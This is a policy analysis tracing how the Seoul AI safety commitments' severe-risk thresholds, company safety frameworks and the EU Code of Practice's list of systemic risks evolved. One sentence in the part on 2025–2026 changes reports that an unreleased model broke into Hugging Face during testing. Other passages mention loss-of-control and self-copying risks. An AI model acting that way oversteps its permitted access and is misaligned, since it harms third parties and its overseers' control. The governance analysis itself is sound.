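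The Chinese company Zhipu promised to set thresholds for severe risks, but the Chinese government did not join the effort to define them. China's AI safety framework of September 2024 includes the same concern about weapons, so the government's absence does not show that it rejected that concern.

### Should the companies have agreed where the thresholds lie?

Early critics objected that the companies had promised to set thresholds but, as Tech Monitor reported, had no common and precise definition of them. For example, one company might decide to stop if a model gives a beginner meaningful help with a known pathogen, while another might stop only if a model can guide an expert to a new one. Both could keep the Seoul promise in full, yet the second would release models that the first would hold back. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* similarly found that the ministers' text "lacked specificity".

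The Center for AI Safety wanted binding law. It argued that companies could break voluntary commitments without serious repercussions, and that the pursuit of profit could weaken safety practices even at companies with good intentions. A reader of the newsletter replied that a company that breaks a public promise can lose the trust of its staff and regulators, and may face legal claims for deceptive advertising or for misleading its shareholders. The reader added that voluntary rules have been the first step towards law in many industries.

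That reply is a good defence of voluntary commitments in general, but it is less persuasive for these. A company faces consequences for breaking its word when outsiders can see that it has done so. If a threshold is vague, or the company can revise it, outsiders may have trouble showing a breach.

The main argument for leaving the thresholds open is that the science is still developing. The companies cited "the evolving state of the science" as a reason their approaches might change, and promised to explain any changes publicly. In the UK government's press release, Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto praised the "flexibility to allow for change as the landscape evolves", and Anna Makanju of OpenAI welcomed the emphasis on refining approaches as the science develops. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to speed up work on shared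 standards. This is plausible because people can compare and debate published thresholds, even bad ones.

Tests of models were still crude in May 2024, so uncertainty was a good reason not to fix a level of capability, but a much weaker reason not to name any harms. The ministers named two the next day without settling how much help would be too much, and the companies could have done the same. Because the companies named none, a safety framework could omit biological weapons altogether.

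### What happened to the shared thresholds?

The closing part of the ministers' statement set out a plan that could have filled this gap. They would work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which risks would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. Since companies were supposed to take input from their home governments, shared proposals could have shaped the companies' own thresholds.

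The UK government presented the ministers' commitment as firmer than it was. Its press release described countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", but the ministers had committed only to try to develop proposals, not to adopt them.

After the summit, in July 2024, the OECD and its partners opened a public consultation on thresholds, which drew 45 participants. That autumn they also surveyed experts, and 166 of the 379 invited took part. The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) reported the results of both the consultation and the survey in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*.

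The statement the experts liked least was that AI companies alone should set thresholds (average score −1.43). They also disliked having companies set them for now and governments later (−1.03), and were less opposed to having governments alone set them (−0.42). The most popular statements were that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). These answers fit poorly with the Seoul arrangement, under which each company sets its own thresholds, though with outside input.

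The experts agreed much less on what should replace it. They agreed that thresholds need a justification but not on what should count as one. They were divided over the role of computing power, and some doubted that thresholds were a suitable tool. Respondents from private companies were less supportive than others of having to notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33). Schuett and colleagues caution that the survey never directly asked whether thresholds were appropriate, so its design may have implied that they were desirable.

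The survey team showed preliminary results to an OECD expert group in November 2024 (OECD, 2025), but the full paper appeared in August 2025, six months after the ministers' own deadline. The paper reports expert opinion on how to design thresholds but does not propose one for chemical or biological weapons.

The final statement from governments at the Paris summit in February 2025 contains no shared thresholds (AI Action Summit, 2025). The signatories praise the earlier summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there", but they do not mention severe risks or weapons. Transformer's *Leaked*, which published a draft before the summit, noted that thresholds were "entirely absent" and that there was no plan to develop them later. The paragraph on safety did not change between that draft and the final text.

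This was partly because the French organisers had other priorities, such as open models, jobs and energy use. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who led preparations for the summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". Support had also weakened elsewhere. China signed the Paris statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom, two of the main backers of the Seoul texts, did not. A British spokesperson complained of a lack of "practical clarity on global governance", according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

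Thresholds came up at the Paris summit outside the main statement. The Australian Government listed the Company Commitments among the subjects of the summit's "Trust in AI" track. The UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and the OECD also held a discussion among experts from AI companies, the EU AI Office, and the nuclear and aviation industries.

The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* explains why those experts found shared thresholds so hard to set. US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. Aviation regulators can use such a number because they have long records of flights and failures. Frontier models are new, change constantly and have many uses, and there are few past incidents from which to estimate a probability. Some participants objected that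 the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

The experts noted that companies often set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, cybersecurity and autonomy, but they warned against groupthink and against applying one standard to every danger when the evidence for each differs. They left some questions open, including what should happen when a model crosses a threshold.

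The UK had said it would "continue to play the leading role" on thresholds. In January 2025, ministers planned to build on the Seoul commitments with binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful models, according to a written answer published by the UK Parliament (2025). That July, an MP asked how the government would make sure companies kept their promises. The minister Feryal Clark replied only that the government expected signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the AI Security Institute was in talks with the major developers (Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

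Another MP later asked whether Britain had a defined threshold of dangerous capability, including for CBRN weapons, that would trigger government action. The minister Kanishka Narayan did not identify one. According to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, the technology department does not set thresholds for risks that belong to other departments, and the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence are responsible for CBRN. Those departments may have secret thresholds, which could guide the government's own response but could not serve as the shared international standard that ministers had discussed in Seoul.

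The next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, focused even less on severe risks. Its declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) concentrates on access to AI, economic growth, skills and energy. It recognises the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", but doesn't mention thresholds, severe risks or weapons. The United States, China and the United Kingdom all endorsed it, giving it signatures that the Seoul and Paris statements had lacked, but it sets out much less for governments to do about severe risks.

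In New Delhi, companies also promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in under-represented languages (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the participants, all of which had signed at Seoul. The new promises left the Seoul commitments in place but added nothing on weapons. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, told Nolan that people had urgently discussed national security risks and loss of control "in the corridors", but that these topics had not reached the official outcome.

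The American position made a revival of the Seoul plan less likely. The White House official Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Perrigo, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, 2026). The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, which could in principle consider thresholds. However, DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) noted that the New Delhi declaration mentioned neither the panel nor the dialogue.

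## Which harms do the companies that signed at Seoul name in their own safety frameworks?

The Company Commitments let each signatory decide which risks were severe. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a safety framework, and all of those except Cohere named biological weapons. Those 11 included all nine American companies with a framework, but only two of the nine signatories based elsewhere, Naver and G42.

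### What the 20 companies published

These counts come from the December 2025 edition of METR's comparison of safety frameworks, a kind of document METR first proposed in 2023. For newer versions of the frameworks, the table below uses the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. "By December 2025" means that METR's comparison includes the document. The "control" column covers loss of control, models that copy themselves, and models that automate AI research.

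| Company | Latest framework | Biological | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Cyberattack | Control | Other harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (US) | Frontier Model Safety Framework, by December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Anthropic (US) | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2, April 2026; Frontier Compliance Framework, March 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Second document only | Yes | Manipulation, second document only |
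| Google (US) | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Manipulation |
| IBM (US) | None, only a summary of existing practices | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Inflection AI (US) | None | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Magic (US) | AGI Readiness Policy, by December 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | – |
| Meta (US) | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Under study | Yes | Yes | – |
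| Microsoft (US) | Frontier Governance Framework, by December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Nvidia (US) | Frontier AI Risk Assessment, by December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Manipulation, unlawful discrimination |
| OpenAI (US) | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025; Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Under study in the first, named in the second | Yes | Yes | Manipulation, second document only |
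| xAI (US) | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Cohere (Canada) | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, by December 2025 | No | No | No | Malware | No | Child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination, insecure code |
| Mistral AI (France) | None | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Naver (South Korea) | AI Safety Framework, by December 2025 | Yes | Yes ("biochemical") | No | No | Yes | – |
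| Samsung (South Korea) | On-device AI Safety Framework, outside METR's comparison | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| G42 (UAE) | Frontier AI Safety Framework, by December 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute (UAE) | None | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Zhipu (China) | None | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| MiniMax (China) | None | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 01.AI (China) | None | – | – | – | – | – | – |

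In METR's comparison, 11 companies name biological weapons and nine name chemical weapons, if Naver's "biochemical" counts as both. Only six name all four CBRN categories. Ten name cyberattack, and Cohere names malware, a closely related concern. The ministers at Seoul had not included cyberattack in their list of examples.

Not every framework that names a weapon sets a capability threshold, meaning a level of capability at which a model becomes too dangerous without new safeguards. METR found such thresholds in nine frameworks, all of which cover biological weapons. Naver and Nvidia mention the weapons but define no threshold, though Naver sets some conditions for stopping a model's release and Nvidia sets some for stopping its development.

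### The companies without a framework

The signatories promised to publish their frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists what each company has released, still includes nothing from 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.

IBM published a summary of its existing AI governance. Samsung published a framework for on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or other product instead of in a data centre. These models have to be small, so they are unlikely to be the ones that help an attacker most.

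Mistral still had no safety framework in June 2026, and the Future of Life Institute gave it the lowest overall score of the nine companies it graded. The institute's reviewers wrote that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI. The company does make public promises about some other harms. Mistral AI's *Child abuse prevention*, for example, commits it to principles for keeping its models from contributing to child sexual abuse, but the company has published no equivalent for weapons.

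Zhipu now calls itself Z.ai, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. It has signed a second set of commitments, from a research institute under China's industry ministry. Companies that sign these agree to assess the "abuse of AI systems in frontier fields", but the passages quoted by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) do not name any weapon. FLI's reviewers criticised Z.ai for leaving the question to the government, which they called "complete passivity". Official Chinese guidance already covers lethal weapons, but it is not binding, and Z.ai had promised in Seoul to set its own thresholds.

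It is harder to tell why MiniMax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute have not published frameworks. They may think the risk is small or that their models are not advanced enough for the commitments to apply, or they may not have done the work. Nationality alone does not explain it, since G42 is from the same country as the Technology Innovation Institute and published a framework.

### How the weapons thresholds differ

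Most of the thresholds describe someone who could not make a weapon alone but could with a model's help. They differ on who that person is, which weapons count, and how far toward making one the model's help has to get them.

Amazon's threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model meets it if it can teach someone without expertise in the subject to "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon", which is a high bar because the novice must be able to use the weapon as well as make it, and do so reliably. G42's threshold covers only biology. A model meets it by helping "an individual with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon, or by helping to design new and much more damaging ones. OpenAI's "High" threshold covers known biological and chemical threats, and the novice only has to be able to create one.

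A model that enables a biology student to produce a known pathogen but gives no help with spreading it would reach OpenAI's threshold and probably G42's, but not Amazon's. If the student were making a nerve agent instead, G42's threshold would not apply.

Several companies also have a threshold for experts, since an expert with a new pathogen could do more damage than a novice with a known one. Microsoft uses a four-level scale that covers both novices and experts. A model is rated "medium" if it gives someone with a relevant PhD some help in developing a known threat. It is rated "high" if it gives that expert meaningful help with a new threat, or gives someone with an ordinary science education meaningful help with a known one. The "critical" level is for highly dangerous new threats, or for a model that makes known ones much easier for people with little skill to develop.

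Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy addressed a broader range of actors than the ministers at Seoul, who had mentioned only non-state actors. Its lower threshold concerned people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, and its upper one covered substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs".

Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, a model reaches the threshold if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. This threshold is closer to what people mean by risk than one based on a student's abilities, but it is harder to measure because nobody has good data on how often such attacks would be tried or would succeed.

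The companies also use different baselines. Google DeepMind compares its model with a world without generative AI, while Amazon compares with other public research and "existing tools, such as internet search". If rival chatbots count as existing tools, Amazon's threshold becomes harder to reach each time a competitor releases a more helpful model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

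xAI measures something else entirely. Its framework discusses CBRN weapons, but the threshold is about how often a model answers a set of forbidden questions on biology and chemistry. The rate must be below one in 20. This is a test of the safeguards and not of what the model knows, so a model with dangerous knowledge passes if it refuses reliably. One advantage is that xAI's rule has a number in it, which most of the others do not. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers objected that nothing in the framework connects a failed test to a decision about release. METR reads it more generously and counts xAI among the companies with conditions for halting a release.

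The companies also set different thresholds for severe or catastrophic harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI sets its threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's compliance framework, which it wrote with legal requirements in mind, sets it at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. A chemical attack that killed 200 people would count as catastrophic under xAI's and Anthropic's thresholds but would fall short of severe harm under OpenAI's.

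### Cohere, Naver and Nvidia

Cohere's framework divides risks into malicious use, such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harmful output, such as results that lead to illegal discrimination or code with security flaws. METR notes that Cohere emphasises domain-specific risks rather than catastrophes. METR also found no capability thresholds or conditions for halting a model in the document, so the framework departs from the common structure as well as the common list of harms.

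This fits the concerns Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, listed at the time of the Seoul summit, none of which involved weapons. It also fits the company's business, which is mainly selling models to other companies. A bank that uses a model to assess loan applications has much more reason to worry about discrimination than about nerve agents. Discrimination and insecure code also already occur, so developers can count cases and check whether a safeguard works.

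Stelling and colleagues provide some indirect support for looking beyond the standard list of harms. They scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn partly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored close to zero on finding risks not yet identified, because they concentrated on set categories such as CBRN and cyberattack. A company that copies the standard list may never consider what its own customers could do with its models.

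But that is a reason to add harms to the list, and it doesn't justify leaving out weapons, as Cohere did. The Company Commitments are about severe risks, and a model could pass every test for bias and secure code and still help someone produce a pathogen. Waiting for actual cases is also a poor approach to weapons because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, some harms from frontier AI could be irreversible or very large, which leaves little opportunity to learn from mistakes.

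A better defence of Cohere would be that its models are not capable enough to matter. If so, the company could set a threshold, explain why its models are well below it, and check again when they improve. Cohere had already made a promise about these weapons when it joined the White House commitments in September 2023. But those commitments covered only models more powerful than any released by then, so Cohere may never have had a model they applied to.

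Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere the lowest score, 8%. The median was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest at 34%. The criteria measure written commitments on catastrophic risk, so a framework about other subjects was bound to score badly. Cohere's low score therefore does not show that its products are dangerous.

Naver departs from the others much less. It divides risks into loss of control and misuse, and METR gives "biochemical weaponization" as its example of misuse. The Bletchley Declaration divided risks in much the same way. Of all the companies' harms, Naver's also most closely match the two in the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Like that statement, Naver's framework has no separate category for cyberattacks, though misuse is broad enough to include them.

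Naver considers biochemical weapons a danger but sets no capability threshold for them, so its framework doesn't specify how much help from a model would be too much. The framework does include rules on how often to test models and when to halt a release.

Nvidia's framework lists CBRN and cyberattack alongside manipulation and large-scale unlawful discrimination, and it bases the level of risk on a model's capabilities, intended use and autonomy. Nvidia's list shows that Cohere did not have to choose between everyday harms and weapons. But METR did not find capability thresholds in Nvidia's framework either, so its longer list comes with weaker rules than the shorter lists of Google or Microsoft.

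### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The list of dangerous weapons has been fairly stable, but the companies have changed which parts of CBRN they cover. OpenAI's first framework, a test version from December 2023, tracked all four categories. In April 2025, OpenAI reduced this to biological and chemical risks and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a group of subjects that needed more research. Google DeepMind expanded its CBRN coverage, from biosecurity alone in its first framework to all four categories in version 3.0.

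OpenAI's narrower list resulted from new criteria, under which the company tracks a risk if it is "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". "Net new" means that the danger would not exist in the same form without AI. Slow or familiar harms, such as bias, are less likely to meet these criteria. A biological attack meets them more easily, while the danger from a chatbot's advice on nuclear weapons is hard to measure outside classified research.

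The 2026 revisions did not remove biological weapons from any framework that the Future of Life Institute reviewed. Google DeepMind appears to have added a lower CBRN level in April. The new version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* distinguishes "critical" levels, which signal severe harm, from "tracked" levels, which signal significant but less severe harm. For CBRN, it has one of each, whereas METR's extracts from version 3.0 contain only a critical level.

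Anthropic kept two CBRN thresholds in the April 2026 version of its policy, one for weapons that already exist and one for new ones. Meta's new framework still covers chemical and biological weapons, adds loss of control, and lists radiological and nuclear risks as an emerging field. It gives numerical test scores for some cyber risks but none for chemical or biological ones. Meta commits to automated tests, red-teaming and studies with human participants, but doesn't specify which results would count as dangerous. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the framework when Meta would have to act, though there may be a good security reason for keeping those details private.

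The larger changes concerned what companies would do after a model reached a threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own as their models approached a danger level. Some made a pause depend on what competitors did. The institute's reviewers called this moving the goalposts, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute is not neutral, since it campaigns for tighter control of AI, but Stelling and colleagues had already found in 2025 that some revisions weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

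A company can therefore keep biological weapons on its list while promising less about them. This affects the most demanding part of the Company Commitments, the promise not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations can't keep its risks below the set thresholds.

Concerns about cyberattacks, rather than weapons, prompted OpenAI's current rewrite of its Preparedness Framework. Constantin reported that the company acted after finding that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyberattack, and after another, unreleased model, during testing, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

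### Did the companies reach the same list independently?

Three companies had published frameworks before they signed at Seoul: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three included biological weapons, according to METR's August 2024 comparison. Anthropic described biological weapons as its "first area of effort" and expected to work on the other CBRN risks and cyberattack soon afterwards. OpenAI tracked cyberattack, CBRN, persuasion and autonomy. Google DeepMind covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research.

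The other nine frameworks in METR's comparison came later, and eight of them name biological weapons, so the share that name them was no higher after the summit than before. Seoul may have led to more frameworks, but it cannot be the reason the first companies named biological weapons.

The ministers' statement does not explain the later lists well either. The ministers listed chemical and biological weapons and loss of control, but not cyberattack. Seven of the nine later frameworks have a category for cyberattack, and G42's has none for loss of control. Naming both biology and cyberattack matches the earlier company frameworks. Only Naver's list looks more like the ministers' list.

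Magic had published its policy by August 2024, before it joined the Seoul signatories. Magic makes AI for writing software, so cyberattack was an obvious danger for it to consider. The policy also names biological weapons, qualified by the word "potentially", though they were not an obvious danger for such a company. METR's list shows no later revision of the policy, so the biological threshold was probably there from the start. Because Magic had not yet made any commitment at Seoul, it must have taken the idea from its own analysis or from other companies.

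Frameworks published before Seoul may still reflect government influence. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already signed the White House commitments, which covered biological and chemical risks, and OpenAI published its first framework after President Biden's executive order. Comparing frameworks from before and after Seoul can rule out Seoul as the origin of the list of harms, but it cannot show how much of the list came from the companies' own judgement and how much from what the US government had asked of them. The companies may also have influenced the White House, since both were discussing the same dangers at the same time.

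There is better evidence that companies borrowed from one another. Microsoft's scale closely follows the one in OpenAI's 2023 framework. Both use the levels low, medium, high and critical. Both rate help for an "existing expert" with a known CBRN threat as medium, and reserve critical for a "highly dangerous novel threat" and for help that puts known threats within reach of people with little or no training. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and could easily have drawn on its work. OpenAI has since replaced that scale.

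Meta and OpenAI also share some unusual criteria for choosing risks. Both require a danger to be plausible, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". The shared wording does not show which company used it first. The shared criteria do help to explain why their lists are alike, since two companies that apply nearly the same criteria to the same technology will tend to select the same harms, even if each does its own analysis.

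Companies can also draw on common sources. The *Publications* page of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists its papers on thresholds for safety frameworks (February 2025) and biosafety thresholds (May 2025). According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI uses the forum's feedback when deciding which risks to track. In August 2025, METR (2025) released an example framework that any company may copy without permission. It drew mainly on the EU's Code of Practice and secondarily on METR's comparison of existing frameworks. A company that starts from this template will probably list CBRN, whether or not it has studied the danger.

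OpenAI and Anthropic now each have one document for their own policy and another that responds to legal requirements, so comparing the two can show what the law adds. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework takes its definition of CBRN risk almost word for word from the Code of Practice. It therefore includes nuclear and radiological risks, which OpenAI had removed from the main list in its own policy a year earlier. It also covers harmful manipulation, which the April 2025 Preparedness Framework does not track. Anthropic's compliance framework covers manipulation and cyberattack, neither of which has a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Legal requirements therefore seem to account for some of the additions to these companies' lists, but not for biological and chemical weapons, which are in all four documents and which both companies had already chosen to include.

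## How did the EU Code of Practice arrive at its list of four risks?

CBRN risks were on the main list in all four versions of the Code of Practice, but the list shrank from six systemic risks in the first draft, of November 2024, to four in the final text, of 10 July 2025: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The drafters merged automated AI research into loss of control. They also took large-scale discrimination off the main list, and several politicians who had negotiated the AI Act protested.

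### Who wrote the Code

The AI Office appointed outside experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups to write the Code, and gave them organisational help and legal advice. The Office chose them for their expertise, experience and independence, which included having no financial interests, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

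One of the four groups covered transparency and copyright, and the other three wrote the rules for models with systemic risk. Of those three, Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance.

Nearly 1,000 stakeholders from industry, academia and civil society could take part in the working groups, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). The chairs received 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

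The chairs had little time to consider the comments. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the second came out three weeks after that deadline. In the second draft, the chairs admitted that they might have left some passages unchanged only because they had not got to them yet.

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry had privileged access to meetings and had its own workshops, according to *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. The chairs had openly listed the workshops for AI companies as part of the process, and by the third draft they also planned some for civil society.

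Torchio and Goodger also report that working-group experts complained that the Commission became much less open in the final months. In the second and third drafts, the chairs explain their main changes in notes. Appendix 1 of the final Code, which lists the risks, has no such notes, so explanations of the last changes are partly guesswork.

### From six risks to four

In the table, "main list" means the risks that every signatory must treat as systemic. "Second group" means other harms that a company might find to be systemic. The drafters renamed this group several times.

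| Harm | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Main list, second of six | Main list, second of five | Main list, second of four | Main list, first of four |
| Cyber offence | Main list, first | Main list, first | Main list, first | Main list, third |
| Loss of control | Main list | Main list, as "loss of human oversight" | Main list | Main list |
| Automated AI research | Main list | Part of loss of oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
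| Manipulation | Main list, with disinformation and elections | Main list, with elections | Main list, without elections | Main list, with democratic processes |
| Illegal discrimination | Main list | Main list | Second group | Second group |
| Privacy | Second group | Second group | Second group | Second group |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Second group | Second group | Second group |
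| Major accidents, critical infrastructure | Second group | Second group | Second group | Second group |
| What a company does about the second group | "May" identify further risks | Commits to "considering" them | Selects any it can reasonably foresee | Follows a set procedure to find which are systemic |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) asked readers which criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic, which risks to add first, and what to do about AI-generated sexual abuse images. The drafters had therefore put CBRN on the list before publishing any test for what belonged there.

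They supplied the criteria in December. Some came from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Others concerned the nature of the harm, such as whether it happens fast, sets off further harm, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people do great damage. Three more were practical:

- Major international frameworks recognise the risk well enough. The first example is the G7's Hiroshima Code of Conduct, followed by interim reports from an international scientific panel and a UN advisory body, and an OECD study.
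- The developer of a model can assess the risk, or could reasonably develop a way to do so.
- Companies, scientists or others have already shown that they can assess parts of it.

CBRN easily meets all three. The first is direct evidence that the drafters looked at other organisations' lists, but it also counts some evidence twice. The G7's list was the source of recital 110, the passage of the AI Act that mentions CBRN, so a drafter who checked both the recital and the G7's Hiroshima Code of Conduct would have found the same words in both.

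The drafters included neither Seoul text among the examples, though they did not present the examples as complete. They cited the Company Commitments in the third draft, but in relation to whether companies disclose the influence that governments and other outsiders have on their decisions.

The other two practical criteria favour harms that companies already test for. This is reasonable up to a point, because a company can hardly comply with a duty to measure something nobody knows how to measure. But a danger that the large developers had neglected would have been hard to add to the list.

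The AI Office added a warning to the second draft that the list might belong in the Office's guidelines instead, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every company, including those that do not sign the Code. In the end, the list stayed in the Code.

In March 2025 the drafters cut the main list to four risks. They said they had "sharpened" it to focus on risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, the first condition in the Act's definition. They called some of the omitted risks serious but said other laws dealt with them better. They named the AI Act's own rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act (which covers online platforms) and the Digital Markets Act (which covers the largest technology companies).

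The drafters also renamed the second group, from "additional risks for consideration" to "other types of risks for potential consideration". They wanted companies to be able to add risks later, and worried about "locking in an inappropriately small set" while so much was uncertain. In the same draft, they removed the practical criteria because they thought these might change and might depend on each company's circumstances.

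### How the final list works

The final list is in Appendix 1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for models with systemic risk. The appendix has four parts.

Appendix 1.1 sets out five types of risk, taken from the Act's definition: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It also gives examples that a company must draw on when it looks for systemic risks. These examples include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health, sexual abuse images and concentration of power.

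**Appendix 1.2** has the tests of a systemic risk. Three characteristics are essential, and they repeat the three conditions in the Act's definition. Six others count towards a finding that a risk is systemic:

- it grows with a model's capabilities
- it grows with the number of people the model reaches
- it can happen faster than anyone can respond
- it can trigger other harms
- it is hard or impossible to reverse
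- a few people or events can cause disproportionate damage.

Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of risk. It names 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies (such as discriminatory bias) and 13 features of a model or its surroundings, such as how easily someone could steal it or remove its safeguards. CBRN capabilities are second on the list of capabilities. The drafters had clarified in December that a capability is not a risk in itself. For example, a model that can provide detailed information about pathogens is more dangerous if anyone can download it and remove its safeguards than if a few vetted scientists use it under supervision.

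Appendix 1.4 lists the four specified systemic risks. A company that signs the chapter must include these four regardless of its view of its own model. For any other harm, it first uses the other three parts of the appendix to decide whether the harm qualifies.

A biological attack would have several of the contributing characteristics. It could kill many people, a small group could start it, and a contagious pathogen could spread before officials noticed. Appendix 1.4 lists CBRN by name, so companies don't have to show that it counts as a systemic risk and can't argue that it doesn't.

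### The wording on CBRN

The entry on CBRN grew with every draft. In November 2024 it covered "dual-use science risks" that enable attacks through, among other things, "weapons development, design, acquisition, and use". Recital 110 lists the same four activities in the same order.

In December the drafters added the idea of lower barriers, which is also in the recital, but limited it to "significantly" lower barriers for "malicious actors". They also added a note that the entry did not affect legitimate research. CDT Europe, the Brussels arm of the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, had pointed out in its comments on the first draft that it is not always obvious whether an analysis will lead to a vaccine or a weapon. The note was gone by March. The final Code instead has a recital that encourages companies to develop methods that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly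 reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities".

The third draft added accidents and the size of the harm. The drafters explained only that they had "refined and expanded" their descriptions. The final text added the release and distribution of weapons, and extended the entry from weapons to "related weapons or materials".

The final entry covers risks from enabling CBRN "attacks or accidents". These include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved", at any stage from the design to the use of related weapons or materials.

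The Code goes well beyond recital 110, which mentions only the ways barriers to entry can fall. It also covers accidents, such as a laboratory worker following a model's bad advice and letting a pathogen escape. Its wording on impact matters for experts because a model might help a trained virologist make a pathogen more contagious, even if the virologist faces few barriers that a model could lower. Several companies had already written thresholds for this situation into their own frameworks.

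"Malicious actors" is also broader than "non-state actors", the term used in the G7 code and the Seoul Ministerial Statement, because it can include governments.

The Code is narrower in one respect, because its example requires a "significant" change, while the recital mentions lower barriers of any size. The entry doesn't define "significant", so a company might try to argue that a model that makes an attack slightly easier falls outside it. The Code's glossary makes this argument harder. It defines "including" as introducing a minimum set of items, so the general phrase about enabling attacks or accidents can cover more than the two examples.

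### The objection about fundamental rights

CDT Europe objected to the list from the start, when discrimination was still on it. The list put cyber offence and CBRN first and discrimination last, which companies might read as an order of importance. CDT Europe asked the drafters either to put the best-documented harms first or to say that the order was random. It argued that research had shown bias in existing models, whereas the added danger from CBRN was still uncertain.

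CDT Europe also found the entry on discrimination too narrow, because it covered only "large-scale" and "illegal" discrimination. A model that harms a small minority might not count as large-scale, even though protecting minorities is the purpose of the law. EU law also leaves some grounds of unfair treatment uncovered, and CDT Europe gave socio-economic status as an example. None of the other entries depended on whether the conduct was illegal. CDT Europe also wanted the list to include child sexual abuse images, intimate images made without consent, and invasions of privacy, including mass surveillance.

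In December, the drafters put these additions in the second group and kept both limits on discrimination. Three months later, they moved discrimination to the second group too.

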